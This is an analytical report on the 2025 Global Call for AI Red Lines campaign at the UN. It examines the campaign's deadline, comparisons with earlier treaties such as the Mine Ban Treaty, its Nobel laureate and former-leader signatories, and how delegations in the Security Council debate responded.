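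However, these rules were less restrictive than they look. The list of speakers was closed, but delegations could submit their texts until two hours before delivery. The first of the four guiding questions, on "key risks, challenges and opportunities", was broad enough to include red lines. A sympathetic minister's main difficulty was getting colleagues at home to approve a position on a new demand in three days.

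The Security Council could not finish its debate on Wednesday and resumed it on Thursday afternoon, when the Dialogue launch also took place. The resumed session lasted just over three hours, according to the United Nations recording *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). A small delegation with one diplomat covering technology had to choose between the two events or leave one early.

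The most serious drawback was that, in the seven months before the launch, the campaign missed its chance to influence the Dialogue's mandate, which governments negotiated for much of 2025. If Segerie's more optimistic colleagues had been right about the 10 days, the campaign could have spent the spring asking the lead negotiators, Spain and Costa Rica, to include red lines in the draft, which could no longer be changed by late September. They might well have refused, because the text needed consensus.

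Transformer saw the lack of support from the US government as the main obstacle, and no launch date would have removed it. The Trump administration had already complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct.

### New Delhi instead of New York?

The main alternative was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which in some ways suited the campaign better. These summits are about AI, so governments send officials who know the subject, and the heads of the leading companies often attend. The Seoul summit had produced the company thresholds that the call refers to, and a UN ceremony could produce nothing comparable.

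But a summit's host sets its agenda, and India was mainly interested in spreading access to AI. PBS noted that the three earlier summits, in Britain, South Korea and France, had produced only non-binding pledges. They also left out much of the world. The United Nations counted 118 countries that took no part in any of the prominent international initiatives on AI governance, and all of those that were member states had a seat in the General Assembly. A campaign about frontier AI needs the United States and China more than it needs those 118 countries, but it also needed votes if it wanted a General Assembly resolution.

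Waiting for the New Delhi summit would also have repeated the mistake of launching too late. Officials normally negotiate a summit declaration before their leaders arrive, so a call published at the opening could not have shaped the document the organizers most wanted to influence. The September launch left 147 days to persuade India and its guests. The organizers planned for states to "endorse initial red lines" at the summit, turning the companies' pledges from Seoul into shared thresholds.

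September was therefore the better of the two dates. A launch in spring 2025 would have been better still, if the team could have managed it, because the idea already had an audience. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, thousands of citizens and experts had asked for enforceable red lines in a consultation for the Paris summit and a related poll. But a call in March with 30 signatures might have had less effect than one in September with more than 200.

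### Counting back from the deadline

The launch on 22 September 2025 left 465 days until 31 December 2026. The campaign's list of next steps shows how little spare time that allowed, especially when read backwards from the last step.

The organizers wanted either the joint ministerial statement or the General Assembly resolution by the end of 2026, though they wrote only that a resolution "could be initiated" by then. A draft with a sponsor might satisfy that wording. Adoption by December was also possible, as the Assembly had adopted a resolution on military AI, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea, on 24 December 2024. But the Assembly's committees do most of their work on drafts in October and November, so a sponsor would have needed a text soon after the 2026 high-level week, which began a year after the launch, with 100 days left before the deadline.

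In the plan, the text would welcome the outcome document from the Dialogue in Geneva in early July, when about 175 days remained. That document was supposed to define clear and verifiable red lines after consultation with scientists, civil society and industry. A consultation on that scale takes months, so somebody with authority would have had to start it by about March.

States were to endorse the first few red lines in New Delhi in February 2026, 318 days before the deadline. For that, India or another influential participant would have had to propose wording by around the end of 2025, so the campaign needed a committed government within roughly three months of Ressa's speech. Later steps in the plan could not easily make up for the lack of one.

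CeSIA also had difficulty raising money. It asked for at least $150,000 on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, to pay for a "2026 diplomatic sprint". In late December, with nine days left to contribute, the page for CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* showed no pledges. CeSIA may have had other funds, but a fifth of the 465 days had passed and it was still looking for the money to "activate" its plan.

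The Assembly's recent work on AI provides a rough test of the campaign's schedule. Going by Security Council Report's dates, governments took 338 days after deciding to create the Panel and the Dialogue to set the rules for the two bodies, and those rules prohibit nothing. Governments had already accepted the idea in principle, and two of them were leading the talks. The campaign allowed 127 days more for a much harder subject, and it started without an agreement in principle or governments leading talks.

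### Fast and slow treaties

The organizers point to earlier agreements as proof that governments can act in time. Their website lists one year for each agreement, sometimes the year governments signed it and sometimes the year it took effect, so the dates don't show how long the negotiations took.

| Agreement | First government proposal or formal start | Signature or adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
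| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | December 2016 | September 2017 | 9 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | December 1997 | 14 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1987 | 30 months |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning | August 2001 | March 2005 | 43 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | 44 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | Nearly 10 years |
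| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | Nearly 13 years |

The starting points are not strictly comparable, since some negotiations began long after the idea was first raised. Still, only the first two agreements took less than 465 days. Neither was on the list in the organizers' LessWrong announcement, but the organizers later added both to the website as evidence that middle powers and civil society can produce binding rules "even when the largest military powers refuse to join".

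The Mine Ban Treaty is the more useful comparison, because its supporters also began with a public deadline. In October 1996 about 50 governments met in Ottawa to discuss anti-personnel mines. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting every country to come back and sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria drafted a text, which governments worked on in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels and completed in Oslo in September 1997. Signing began on 3 December 1997, 424 days after Axworthy's invitation, and 122 states signed in Ottawa.

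The AI campaign gave itself 41 days more than Canada took to get the landmine treaty signed. But Lloyd Axworthy, as Canada's foreign minister, could offer a venue, assign diplomats and telephone other foreign ministers as an equal. Ressa and the organizers could set a deadline but could not invite governments to a negotiation. A foreign minister who had adopted that deadline in New Delhi would have had three-quarters of the time Canada took.

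Axworthy's fourteen months also came at the end of a longer effort. Charities had been campaigning together for a ban since 1992. Earlier in 1996, governments had tried to restrict mines through existing weapons talks. Many found the result too weak, but by October governments knew the arguments and each other's positions. The AI campaign could draw on the 2024 statement from Beijing and the company pledges from Seoul, but no group of governments had yet tried to negotiate a list of red lines.

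The mine campaigners also wanted to ban something simpler. Diplomats argued about the definition of an anti-personnel mine, but everyone could see one, and surgeons could describe what it did. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement worried about this difference, noting that people had seen real examples of the dangers of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons before they wrote treaties on them. The mine treaty also has relatively light enforcement. Members report on their own stockpiles and may question one another, with fact-finding missions as a last resort, but the treaty has no permanent inspectorate of the kind the AI campaign wants.

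The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the treaty, but it still did a lot of good because a country can clear its own fields without their permission. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out the governments that regulate most of the leading developers. Members could still use access to their markets as leverage. Russell told reporters that governments could "require developers to prove safety as a condition of market access", as they do with medicines. That might work for a large bloc such as the European Union, but a small country would risk losing access to the best models.

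The cloning declaration is the more worrying precedent. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban human reproductive cloning, a practice hardly any government defended. Other states insisted that it also ban cloning for medical research. Negotiators never resolved the dispute, and after three and a half years the Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Broad agreement on reproductive cloning had not stopped governments from fighting over what else the text should cover. The AI campaign listed ten example red lines on its website, which left plenty of room for similar disputes.

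The ozone agreements suggest that a short deadline is more practical for a general agreement than for specific limits. In 1985, governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate but set no limits on any chemical. They added the limits in Montreal two and a half years later, with the United States among those pushing for them. Russell proposed the same type of agreement for AI, one that diplomats could update as the technology changed. A sponsoring government might have produced a first, general text within 465 days. That text would not have delivered the "operational" red lines that the call demanded by the end of 2026, because the prohibitions would have come later.

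## Nobel laureates and former heads of state as messengers

The organizers relied on people whom ministers would recognize and might agree to meet, because nobody in the AI campaign could summon governments as Lloyd Axworthy had for the landmine treaty. They listed former heads of state first and Nobel laureates second in the title of the press release.

### Who signed, and how the organizers counted

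| | Launch, September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 200 | More than 300 |
| Organizations | 70 | More than 90 |
| Prizewinners | 10 Nobel laureates | 15 Nobel or Turing winners |
| Former leaders | 9 former heads of state or ministers | 11 former heads of state and ministers |

The September figures come from the Global Call for AI Red Lines press release, and the July figures come from the campaign's website. The number of individual signatories grew by about half in ten months, but few of the new ones were famous. The count of prizewinners rose mainly because the organizers broadened the category. At launch they counted only Nobel laureates and named Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao separately as Turing Award winners. Including those two, the launch list had at least 12 prizewinners, so it has gained at most three since.

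The Global Call for AI Red Lines website displays 65 signatories with their titles. Nine of them won a Nobel Prize themselves: Maria Ressa and Juan Manuel Santos for peace, Joseph Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu and Oliver Hart for economics, Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield and Giorgio Parisi for physics, and Jennifer Doudna for chemistry. Three more belonged to bodies that won the peace prize. Ahmet Üzümcü received it on behalf of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which he then led, and Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini held posts in the UN's climate panel. Three other signatories, Bengio, Yao and Joseph Sifakis, have the Turing Award but no Nobel. Unless somebody has left the list, the ten "Nobel laureates" at launch must have included at least one person whose organization won the prize.

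The site's labels make this clear ("on behalf of the OPCW"), but the total spread without them. Malay Mail's *Scientists, Nobel laureates say AI must not cross red lines* (2025), for example, gives "10 Nobel laureates" in its second paragraph.

The category "Former heads of state and ministers" combines two different ranks. Going by the titles on the site, ten of the eleven signatories counted there are three former heads of state (Mary Robinson of Ireland, Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru), one former head of government (Enrico Letta of Italy) and six former ministers, including Yanis Varoufakis, Greece's finance minister, and Brice Lalonde, France's environment minister. The eleventh may be Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly, although the organizers' press release lists him under "policymakers". Readers who see the total under a headline about heads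 of state will probably assume it includes more than three presidents. Counts of the category also differed at launch, when CoinGeek counted eight and the organizers counted nine.

The site gives at least one incorrect title, describing Gustavo Béliz, a former Argentine minister, as "Former Governor of Argentina". Only the country's provinces have governors. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organization that signed the call, repeated the title in its announcement, *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*.

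The more serious weakness is where the former leaders come from. Nine of the ten served in Europe or Latin America, and the tenth is Audrey Tang, the first digital minister of Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN. None served in the national government of the United States or China, whose consent matters most for frontier AI, or of India, the host of the next AI summit, and none is a former African leader. The highest-ranking American politician listed is Scott Wiener, a state senator from California.

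### What each could offer a diplomat

The former presidents' main value to the campaign was private access to decision-makers. They can't instruct a delegation, but they can usually get a meeting with someone who can. Robinson and Santos also belong to The Elders, a group of independent former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. Santos chairs it, as Robinson did before him, and Robinson was also the UN's High Commissioner for Human Rights. The organizers made little public use of the former presidents. The press release quotes six signatories and the website eight, none of them a former head of state or government.

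Üzümcü had more directly relevant experience than anyone else on the list. The call asks for red lines that outsiders can verify, and he ran the OPCW, which verifies the ban on chemical weapons. A diplomat who doubts that governments would let inspectors into AI laboratories could ask him how they came to let inspectors into chemical plants. They could also discuss the limits of the comparison, since an inspector can measure a stockpile and watch it being destroyed, while a developer can copy a model in minutes. His statement for the campaign says only that preventing irreversible damage from AI is in "our vital common interest", and doesn't draw on this experience. The OPCW has since begun to list the ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons, in a March 2026 report that the campaign suggests as a basis for red lines.

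Kőrösi presided over the General Assembly for a year, so he knows how to get a sponsor for a draft resolution and which delegations are likely to object. The campaign needed this knowledge because a General Assembly resolution was one of its two routes to an agreement. But his published remark reads like a computer scientist's, and the list already had many computer scientists. He predicts that humanity will meet an intelligence higher than its own "within a few years" and warns that it has not prepared.

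Hinton and Bengio can answer a minister's likely first question, whether serious scientists believe the warnings about AI. Bengio is the most cited living scientist and chairs an international report on the safety of advanced AI. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Hinton left Google so that he could speak openly about the dangers. Neither has any special authority on what governments can agree to, and other scientists dispute their forecasts. Gary Marcus signed the same text but doubted its use of the word "soon".

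Four prominent Chinese academics signed. Three are at Tsinghua University: Yao, the governance scholar Xue Lan, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The fourth, Yi Zeng, heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which signed as an organization, as did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These signatures weaken the objection that restraint is pointless because China would never accept it. The signatories cannot speak for the Chinese government, but people in their positions would probably not have signed a demand that it strongly opposed. Tang's signature complicates matters slightly, because China objects when anyone treats Taiwan's officials as ministers of a state. Even a Chinese diplomat who sympathized with the call would find it awkward to circulate this list.

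The employees of AI companies who signed make a similar point about industry. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder; Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind; Peter Norvig of Google; and Jason Clinton, who is responsible for information security at Anthropic. A government that fears looking ignorant about technology can point to them. However, they signed as individuals, and their employers did not sign.

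The best-known company leaders did not sign either. Jackson notes that Elon Musk had signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had backed a statement that reducing the risks of AI should be a global priority. None of the three joined the call for red lines. Jackson thinks the crucial difference is that the call demands binding rules, and adds that by one estimate companies keep only about 52% of their voluntary promises on AI safety. That is plausible, but it's also possible that nobody asked them to sign, or that they disliked the wording. In any case, Pachocki signed and his chief executive did not, which gives diplomats some indication of how far a company's staff can speak for it.

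### What Ressa said

Ressa was the only person on the list with a place at the Assembly's podium that morning. She was also the only one who could discuss AI in terms many diplomats already understood, because she had spent years warning governments about lies on social media.

The UN's *High-level event to mark the 80th anniversary* (2025) calls her and the other two guests, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Gro Harlem Brundtland, "eminent speakers". All three were Nobel laureates or former heads of state or government, so the UN evidently favors the same type of messenger as the campaign. Johnson Sirleaf and Brundtland had both signed an earlier statement by The Elders asking for global regulation of AI, but neither is named on the campaign's site. Johnson Sirleaf would have given the campaign a former African leader, which it lacked.

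Ressa urged governments to "define what AI should never be allowed to do", according to the Wikipedia article on the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Most of her speech seems to have been about other subjects. Lagon, a Philippine newspaper columnist, summarizes it at length in *When facts become survival*. He reports that Ressa called the integrity of information "the mother of all battles" and said that more than 240 journalists had died in Gaza. He says she also proposed that governments end the impunity of big technology companies, that societies build institutions people trust, and that everyone connect the fight for facts with the struggles for peace, inclusion and the climate.

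Lagon mentions AI once, as a source of convincing false evidence, and never mentions the campaign. He had apparently picked up its phrase, though, because he suggests that Philippine politicians set "their own red lines", such as a ban on anonymous government pages and taxpayer-funded troll farms. Malor (2025), in *UNGA80*, says even less about AI. His article about Ressa's warning opens with companies that trample on facts to speed up disinformation, and the words "using AI" appear there in brackets.

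Two writers who admired Ressa's remarks took her message to be about disinformation. The UN's news story about the ceremony does not name her, and Xinhua's *World leaders call for renewed commitment to UN Charter* (2025) leads with multilateralism and the Charter.

This was partly unavoidable, since she would have annoyed her hosts if she had ignored the UN's brief for the ceremony and read out a petition. Her framing also has advantages, because far more governments have seen a manipulated election than a program that copies itself, and the call lists disinformation and manipulation among its risks. But a listener who agreed with every word might reasonably have concluded that she wanted stricter rules for Facebook. Those rules don't require an agreement on AI, and they would do nothing about pathogens or loss of control. She gave the campaign its best platform of the week, but she divided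 the speech between its demand and a cause she had served for much longer.

### Do famous names persuade officials?

Neither the press release nor the campaign's website cites an experiment or survey showing that laureates or former presidents change officials' minds. A proper test would involve sending the same text to comparable officials, with the famous names attached for only some of them, and comparing what they did. The campaign could hardly have run such a test, because it was trying to win over every government at once and published a single list. The available evidence on the choice of messengers is weaker, and most of it concerns the press.

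The names clearly helped with reporters, but not those of the former presidents, whom the organizers put first in the title of their press release. Malay Mail's headline mentioned scientists and Nobel laureates, Transformer's mentioned laureates and AI developers, and The Standard's mentioned only scientists. None of the three mentioned former presidents. CoinGeek listed the Nobel winners before the former leaders, and Media Rights Agenda mentioned "10 Nobel Prize winners" in its first sentence. These are only a handful of articles, but they fit the idea that the former leaders were more useful in private meetings than for publicity.

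Signatories also seem to interest people most in their own countries. When Media Rights Agenda announced that it had joined, it highlighted two Nigerians whom few foreign reporters noticed: Gbenga Sesan, who runs a digital rights organization, and Adetola Salau, an adviser to the education minister. The campaign needed one government to sponsor a text, so a respected former minister from each of five or six likely sponsor countries might have been more useful than a fourth Nobel-winning economist.

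The criticism that the laureates were speaking outside their fields is strongest against the call's claim that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". Parisi studied disordered physical systems, and Stiglitz did not win his prize for work on neural networks. But many of the signatories have expertise relevant to the rest of the call. Doudna helped to develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR and can speak about engineered pandemics. Ressa knows disinformation, Stiglitz and Acemoglu know labour markets, and Santos and Üzümcü know international security. Hart won for work on contracts that cannot provide for every circumstance, and a treaty on a changing technology would have the same problem. On the claim about AI surpassing human capabilities, most of them have to trust people like Hinton and Bengio, as a minister would. A sceptical official could fairly say that the nine laureates do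 not amount to nine independent opinions on that forecast.

Former leaders also cannot commit their countries to anything. Robinson's signature, for example, does not bind Ireland. The campaign softened its text to get such people, leaving out the word "extinction" so that heads of state and organizations would not refuse to sign. This weakens the usual argument for former leaders, which is that they can say what serving leaders cannot because they have no coalition to hold together and no ally to offend.

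At least two of the former heads of state might have accepted the word "extinction". The Elders' *Elders urge global co-operation to manage risks and share benefits*, published while Robinson chaired the group, carries the names of both Robinson and Santos. In it, The Elders wrote that AI's rate of progress, without proper global regulation, "poses an existential threat to humanity". That phrase is at least as alarming as anything in the call, though it does not use the word "extinction". The drafters may have softened the call more than Robinson and Santos would have asked, although Letta, Sagasti and the organizations could have been more cautious.

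The hardest objection to answer is that no serving head of government signed. A prime minister's signature would probably have brought the support of that country's diplomats. But prime ministers seldom sign open letters by charities, since they can issue their own statements. A year later, serving leaders made their own call at the UN to "rein in" the race to superintelligence, in the words of Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The signatories closest to government on the campaign's list were Salau, an education adviser in Nigeria, and Tang, who is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Neither could have tabled anything in the Assembly, since Salau's role was advisory and Taiwan is not a UN member.

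The choice of messengers probably also hurt the campaign in Washington. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and the list is full of people who built their careers in or around international institutions: a former UN human rights commissioner, a former Assembly president, the former head of a treaty body. Those credentials appeal to officials in Brasília or Madrid, but they would confirm the fears of an American official who already suspects that red lines are a path to UN control. The campaign's site doesn't display a retired US general or a former Republican cabinet member, either of whom would have been a better messenger for that audience.

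### The Elders' declaration of March 2026

Six months after the launch, seven people on the campaign's list were among the 16 signatories of another appeal, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), dated 27 March. They were Santos, Robinson, Ressa, Bengio, Zeng, Stuart Russell and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. Santos and Robinson signed with three other former leaders, Brundtland, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia. Most of the other signatories are academics, including the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Wendy Hall and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman.

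The declaration's signatories ask governments to "manage" AI with urgency, and they reject the arguments that technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies can regulate themselves and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. They do not ask for any prohibition or a treaty, and the declaration does not use the phrase "red lines" or mention the campaign's deadline, which was then 279 days away. Their only specific request about international institutions is for "a more inclusive global dialogue on AI governance", with an essential role for the UN, whose Global Dialogue was by then half a year old.

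The declaration also lists different dangers from the call. It names three urgent areas: peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment. The environmental concerns, which are new, include the electricity and water that data centres use. The declaration omits the loss of human control over AI systems, which the call had included. It is more direct than the call about weapons, saying that armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons "prematurely" and that these systems already enable violations of international law.

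The call for a more inclusive dialogue was a retreat from The Elders' earlier position. In their statement calling AI an existential threat, they had wanted a new global architecture modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Robinson and Santos have therefore backed something like a nuclear inspectorate for AI, then red lines by the end of 2026, and then a more inclusive dialogue. The three are compatible, and a supporter would say that each text suited its moment. But a foreign minister who received the last two within six months could choose the easier one and still claim to have listened to both former presidents.

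The new co-signatories probably explain part of the change. Researchers such as Suchman and Crawford work on the harms of systems already in use, and the declaration says that AI safety "must be broadened" to include social, political and economic effects. A text that both they and Bengio could sign was likely to be general, whereas the red lines campaign had kept a deadline.

The vaguer demand did attract someone closer to power. Philip Thigo signed as Kenya's special envoy on technology and is the only signatory listed as a current representative of a UN member state. The declaration drew immediate coverage in Kenya, where Citizen Digital's *Former presidents, Nobel Laureate and global AI experts urge governments to act* (2026) carries a picture of Thigo with Santos. Since the declaration contains no red lines, his signature doesn't show whether Kenya would accept any. Crawford may offer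 another channel to a government. The campaign's site lists her as a professor and a Microsoft researcher, while The Elders add that she sits on the Spanish prime minister's AI council, and Spain had co-led the talks on the UN's new AI bodies.

Laureates gathered again in July 2026, at the Vatican, for an assembly on nuclear weapons and AI. Santos signed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) there, and Global Issues' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026) lists Ressa and Romano Prodi, a former prime minister of Italy, among the participants. According to Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026), the participants warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was eroding human control over existential decisions, and urged world leaders to halt both arms races. Their warning was much closer to the campaign than The Elders' declaration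 had been, because the campaign's first example of a possible red line is human control of nuclear launches.

By then Ressa's standing at the UN had changed. On 8 April Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, had presented her with an award for global leadership. IGP's *We the Peoples 2026* (2026), a notice from her institute at Columbia University, already describes her as co-chair of the Scientific Panel. She could now reach governments far more easily than when she announced the call. But the Panel must not prescribe policy, so she has to be careful about urging the governments that receive its reports to adopt a prohibition. The campaign's site still lists her as a laureate, a professor and the head of the news site Rappler, but does not mention the Panel.

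## Whether any delegation took up the call during the week

No delegation appears to have cited or endorsed the Global Call between 22 and 30 September 2025. Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, came closest on 25 September, when he suggested that the Security Council consider "red lines" for AI and gave three examples, but he did not mention the campaign. More than a dozen other delegations wanted prohibitions or binding rules, but most were talking about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, which governments had been discussing for years.

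The record is most complete for the Council's debate on AI, where 76 member states spoke over three days. The United Nations published automatic transcripts of all three sittings. For the general debate and the launch of the Global Dialogue, the evidence consists of a few published speeches, quotations and news reports. A favourable mention of the call in one of the many other speeches could have gone unnoticed, although neither CSIS nor Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reports one.

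### Six steps of uptake

Some government responses to a campaign are much more significant than others, so it helps to distinguish them and identify what evidence would show that each one occurred.

| Step | What the government does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engages | Meets the organizers or sends someone to their events | A named official and a dated meeting |
| 2. Uses the phrase | Speaks of "red lines" for AI | A transcript or written statement |
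| 3. Cites the call | Names the campaign or clearly describes it | The same, with a reference nobody could mistake |
| 4. Endorses it | Supports an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | A statement by someone who can speak for the government |
| 5. Proposes text | Circulates wording for a resolution or declaration | A draft with a sponsor |
| 6. Adopts text | Votes for the wording or signs it | The final document and a list of supporters |

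A government could take up the call without going through every step. If one had proposed a text without meeting the organizers, the campaign would still have had what it wanted, whether or not it got credit. The first step is the easiest to overrate, because an official who opens a conference may know nothing about the petition its hosts support.

The second step is also weak evidence. In diplomacy, a red line is usually a position that a government refuses to give up, so a minister who mentions red lines on AI might be defending national sovereignty against the kind of agreement the campaign wants. Other groups had also used the phrase in appeals to the UN. The Washington-based Center for AI and Digital Policy urged member states earlier in 2025 to set "clear red lines" against AI systems that are unscientific or incompatible with human rights, and it repeated the demand in its recommendations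 for the 2025 Assembly. A delegate could therefore have picked up the phrase from those recommendations without having heard of the campaign.

A 2026 deadline is also weak evidence that a delegation was taking up the call. António Guterres told the Council on 24 September that he wanted a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons "by next year", repeating an earlier request. A minister who asked for a prohibition by 2026 was probably supporting the Secretary-General.

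### What delegations told the Security Council

The delegations in the Council debate had a chance to hear about the call. Before they spoke, Yoshua Bengio said in a briefing by video link that some 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had come together that week to support "international red lines to prevent unacceptable AI risks". He did not mention the campaign's name or its deadline. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, omits the passage, so a diplomat who relied on the summary would have missed it.

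Some of the leaders present responded to Bengio, but on points other than the call. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, ended by agreeing with him about transparency and the lack of trust between countries. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said there was "only one way forward, resilience", and then listed the international safety report, which Bengio chairs, among Britain's efforts. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, recalled the 2024 Seoul summit, which his government had hosted with Britain. Neither Lee nor Lammy mentioned the thresholds that companies had promised there, although the call asks governments to build on them.

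Martínez spoke the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the Council could consider red lines for AI developments that threaten peace, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, AI that copies itself without human involvement, and AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. These examples are much better evidence of a link to the call than the phrase "red lines" alone. All three appear on the campaign's website, and self-improvement and self-replication are concerns of the researchers behind the call, whereas CAIDP's demands were about human rights and weapons. But the examples also appear in the Beijing scientists' statement of March 2024, so his ministry could have found them there. Guatemala reached the second step, and its statement drew on the same ideas as the call, but it is impossible to tell whether the campaign prompted it.

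His suggestion also had practical limits. Guatemala was not a member of the Council, he offered no wording, and the United States could have vetoed any binding resolution. Another 45 member states spoke after him on Thursday and Friday, and none took the idea further.

In these statements, the other delegations in the table below neither used the phrase nor referred to the call, so they reached none of the six steps. Their words come from the automatic transcripts, which contain errors such as labeling the Liechtenstein speaker as Lithuanian.

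| Delegation | What it wanted to limit | Its words |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Self-improving and self-copying AI; help with weapons of mass destruction | The Council "could consider establishing red lines" |
| Sierra Leone | Generative AI used against civilians | "outright prohibition" |
| Pakistan | Applications without meaningful human control | "should be prohibited" |
| Morocco | Terrorists' access to AI capabilities | "a similar approach to that of its Resolution 1540" |
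| Poland | Use of AI against people in armed conflict | "enforce standards limiting its use against humans" |
| Nepal | Turning AI into a weapon | Never, "under all circumstances" |
| Holy See | Technology that replaces human judgment on life and death | "inviolable boundaries that must never be breached" |
| Ecuador | Military AI, with a ban on autonomous weapons | "new legally binding international regulatory framework" |
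| Costa Rica | Autonomous weapons | "clear rules and prohibitions as soon as possible" |
| Portugal | Autonomous weapons | "an international treaty" |
| Liechtenstein | Autonomous weapons | "redouble our efforts to prohibit" |
| Dominican Republic | Autonomous weapons | "join the call to prohibit" |
| Panama | Autonomous weapons | "We reject the development and use" |
| Maldives | Autonomous weapons | "a moratorium on autonomous lethal decisions" |
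| Malta | Autonomous weapons | "do not have a place in the battlefield" |
| Bulgaria | Autonomous weapons | "prohibitions and regulations" |
| France | Autonomous weapons | "a future international regulatory instrument" |
| China | Autonomous weapons | "prevent the emergence" |
| Brazil | Machines making life-and-death decisions | "clear rules and safeguards" |

Australia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Germany and several others said humans must keep the decision to kill, but did not ask for a ban or a treaty. The Dominican Republic's "call" was the older one about weapons, but someone searching the transcripts could easily mistake it for support for the Global Call.

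The scale has an obvious weakness here. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, speaking for the Holy See, described a red line almost exactly as the campaign defines one, but the scale gives him no credit because he used different words. However, the Holy See was asking for a moratorium and a treaty on autonomous weapons, which it could have wanted even if the campaign had not existed.

Nearly everything in the table concerns what armed forces and terrorists may do with AI. Only Guatemala asked the Council to limit what frontier AI systems themselves can do. This is partly because the Council deals with peace and security. Still, the debate was broad enough for Egypt's representative to raise artificial general intelligence, and for Belarus's foreign minister to quote his president's warning that self-teaching AI could doom humanity. Neither asked for a specific prohibition on such systems.

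Morocco's idea deserves more attention than it received. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI would bind every government without years of ratification. However, it would only control who obtains dangerous capabilities, so companies could keep building them.

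António Costa, president of the European Council, called for "regulation before it is too late" and urged the rest of the world to match the ambition of the EU's AI Act. The Act already bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, which is on the campaign's list. Costa did not mention those bans, though he could have offered them as a starting point.

Other governments were wary of limits. India's representative said that "stigmatization of technologies should be avoided" and that nobody should restrict access to AI for development. Israel's representative wanted a "cautious and measured approach" to constraints on military uses. On the last day, Thailand's representative told the Council that non-binding guidelines on autonomous weapons were "a practical first step", according to the United Nations transcript.

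Russia's representative raised the objection most relevant to red lines on AI uses. He complained that the rules Western countries were promoting divided AI applications "into good and bad", and asked who would decide which was which. But he also warned that a race to outpace rivals could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Russia wanted states to negotiate universal agreements in bodies open to all of them, and considered the Council the wrong place.

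### Support for the UN forum

Many governments were enthusiastic about the new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue but said nothing about prohibitions. Their enthusiasm does not show support for red lines. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* lists safety, human rights, transparency and open-source development among the Dialogue's topics, but no prohibitions.

China is the most important case, because no agreement on frontier AI would mean much without it. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, told the Council that the UN should play the central role in governing AI and that AI must remain under human control. He came close to calling for a prohibition only on autonomous weapons, whose emergence he wanted to prevent, but he didn't propose a treaty. He was much more specific about American export controls, which he attacked as "high fences around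 a small yard". At the Dialogue's launch the following day, China warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", CSIS reports. Beijing wanted a say in the rules and access to the technology, and according to CSIS it also saw UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership. These positions are compatible with a ban on self-replicating AI, but China did not request one in these statements.

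Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the two bodies, so the campaign might have hoped for more from Spain. Its foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, told the Council that military AI should be explainable, traceable, verifiable and under human control. He asked for "principles and actions" to guarantee this but did not propose any prohibition. The United Nations' *UNGA80 / AI GOVERNANCE GLOBAL DIALOGUE* quotes Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez at Thursday's launch calling AI "an invisible network" in daily life and praising its benefits for science, business and public services.

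Costa Rica went further than Spain. Its foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. He also thought AI should never replace people "where one mistake could be a global catastrophe", and proposed adding the risks of AI to the next review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Costa Rica was therefore more promising than Spain for the campaign to approach, although his proposals were about military AI, which the Dialogue cannot discuss.

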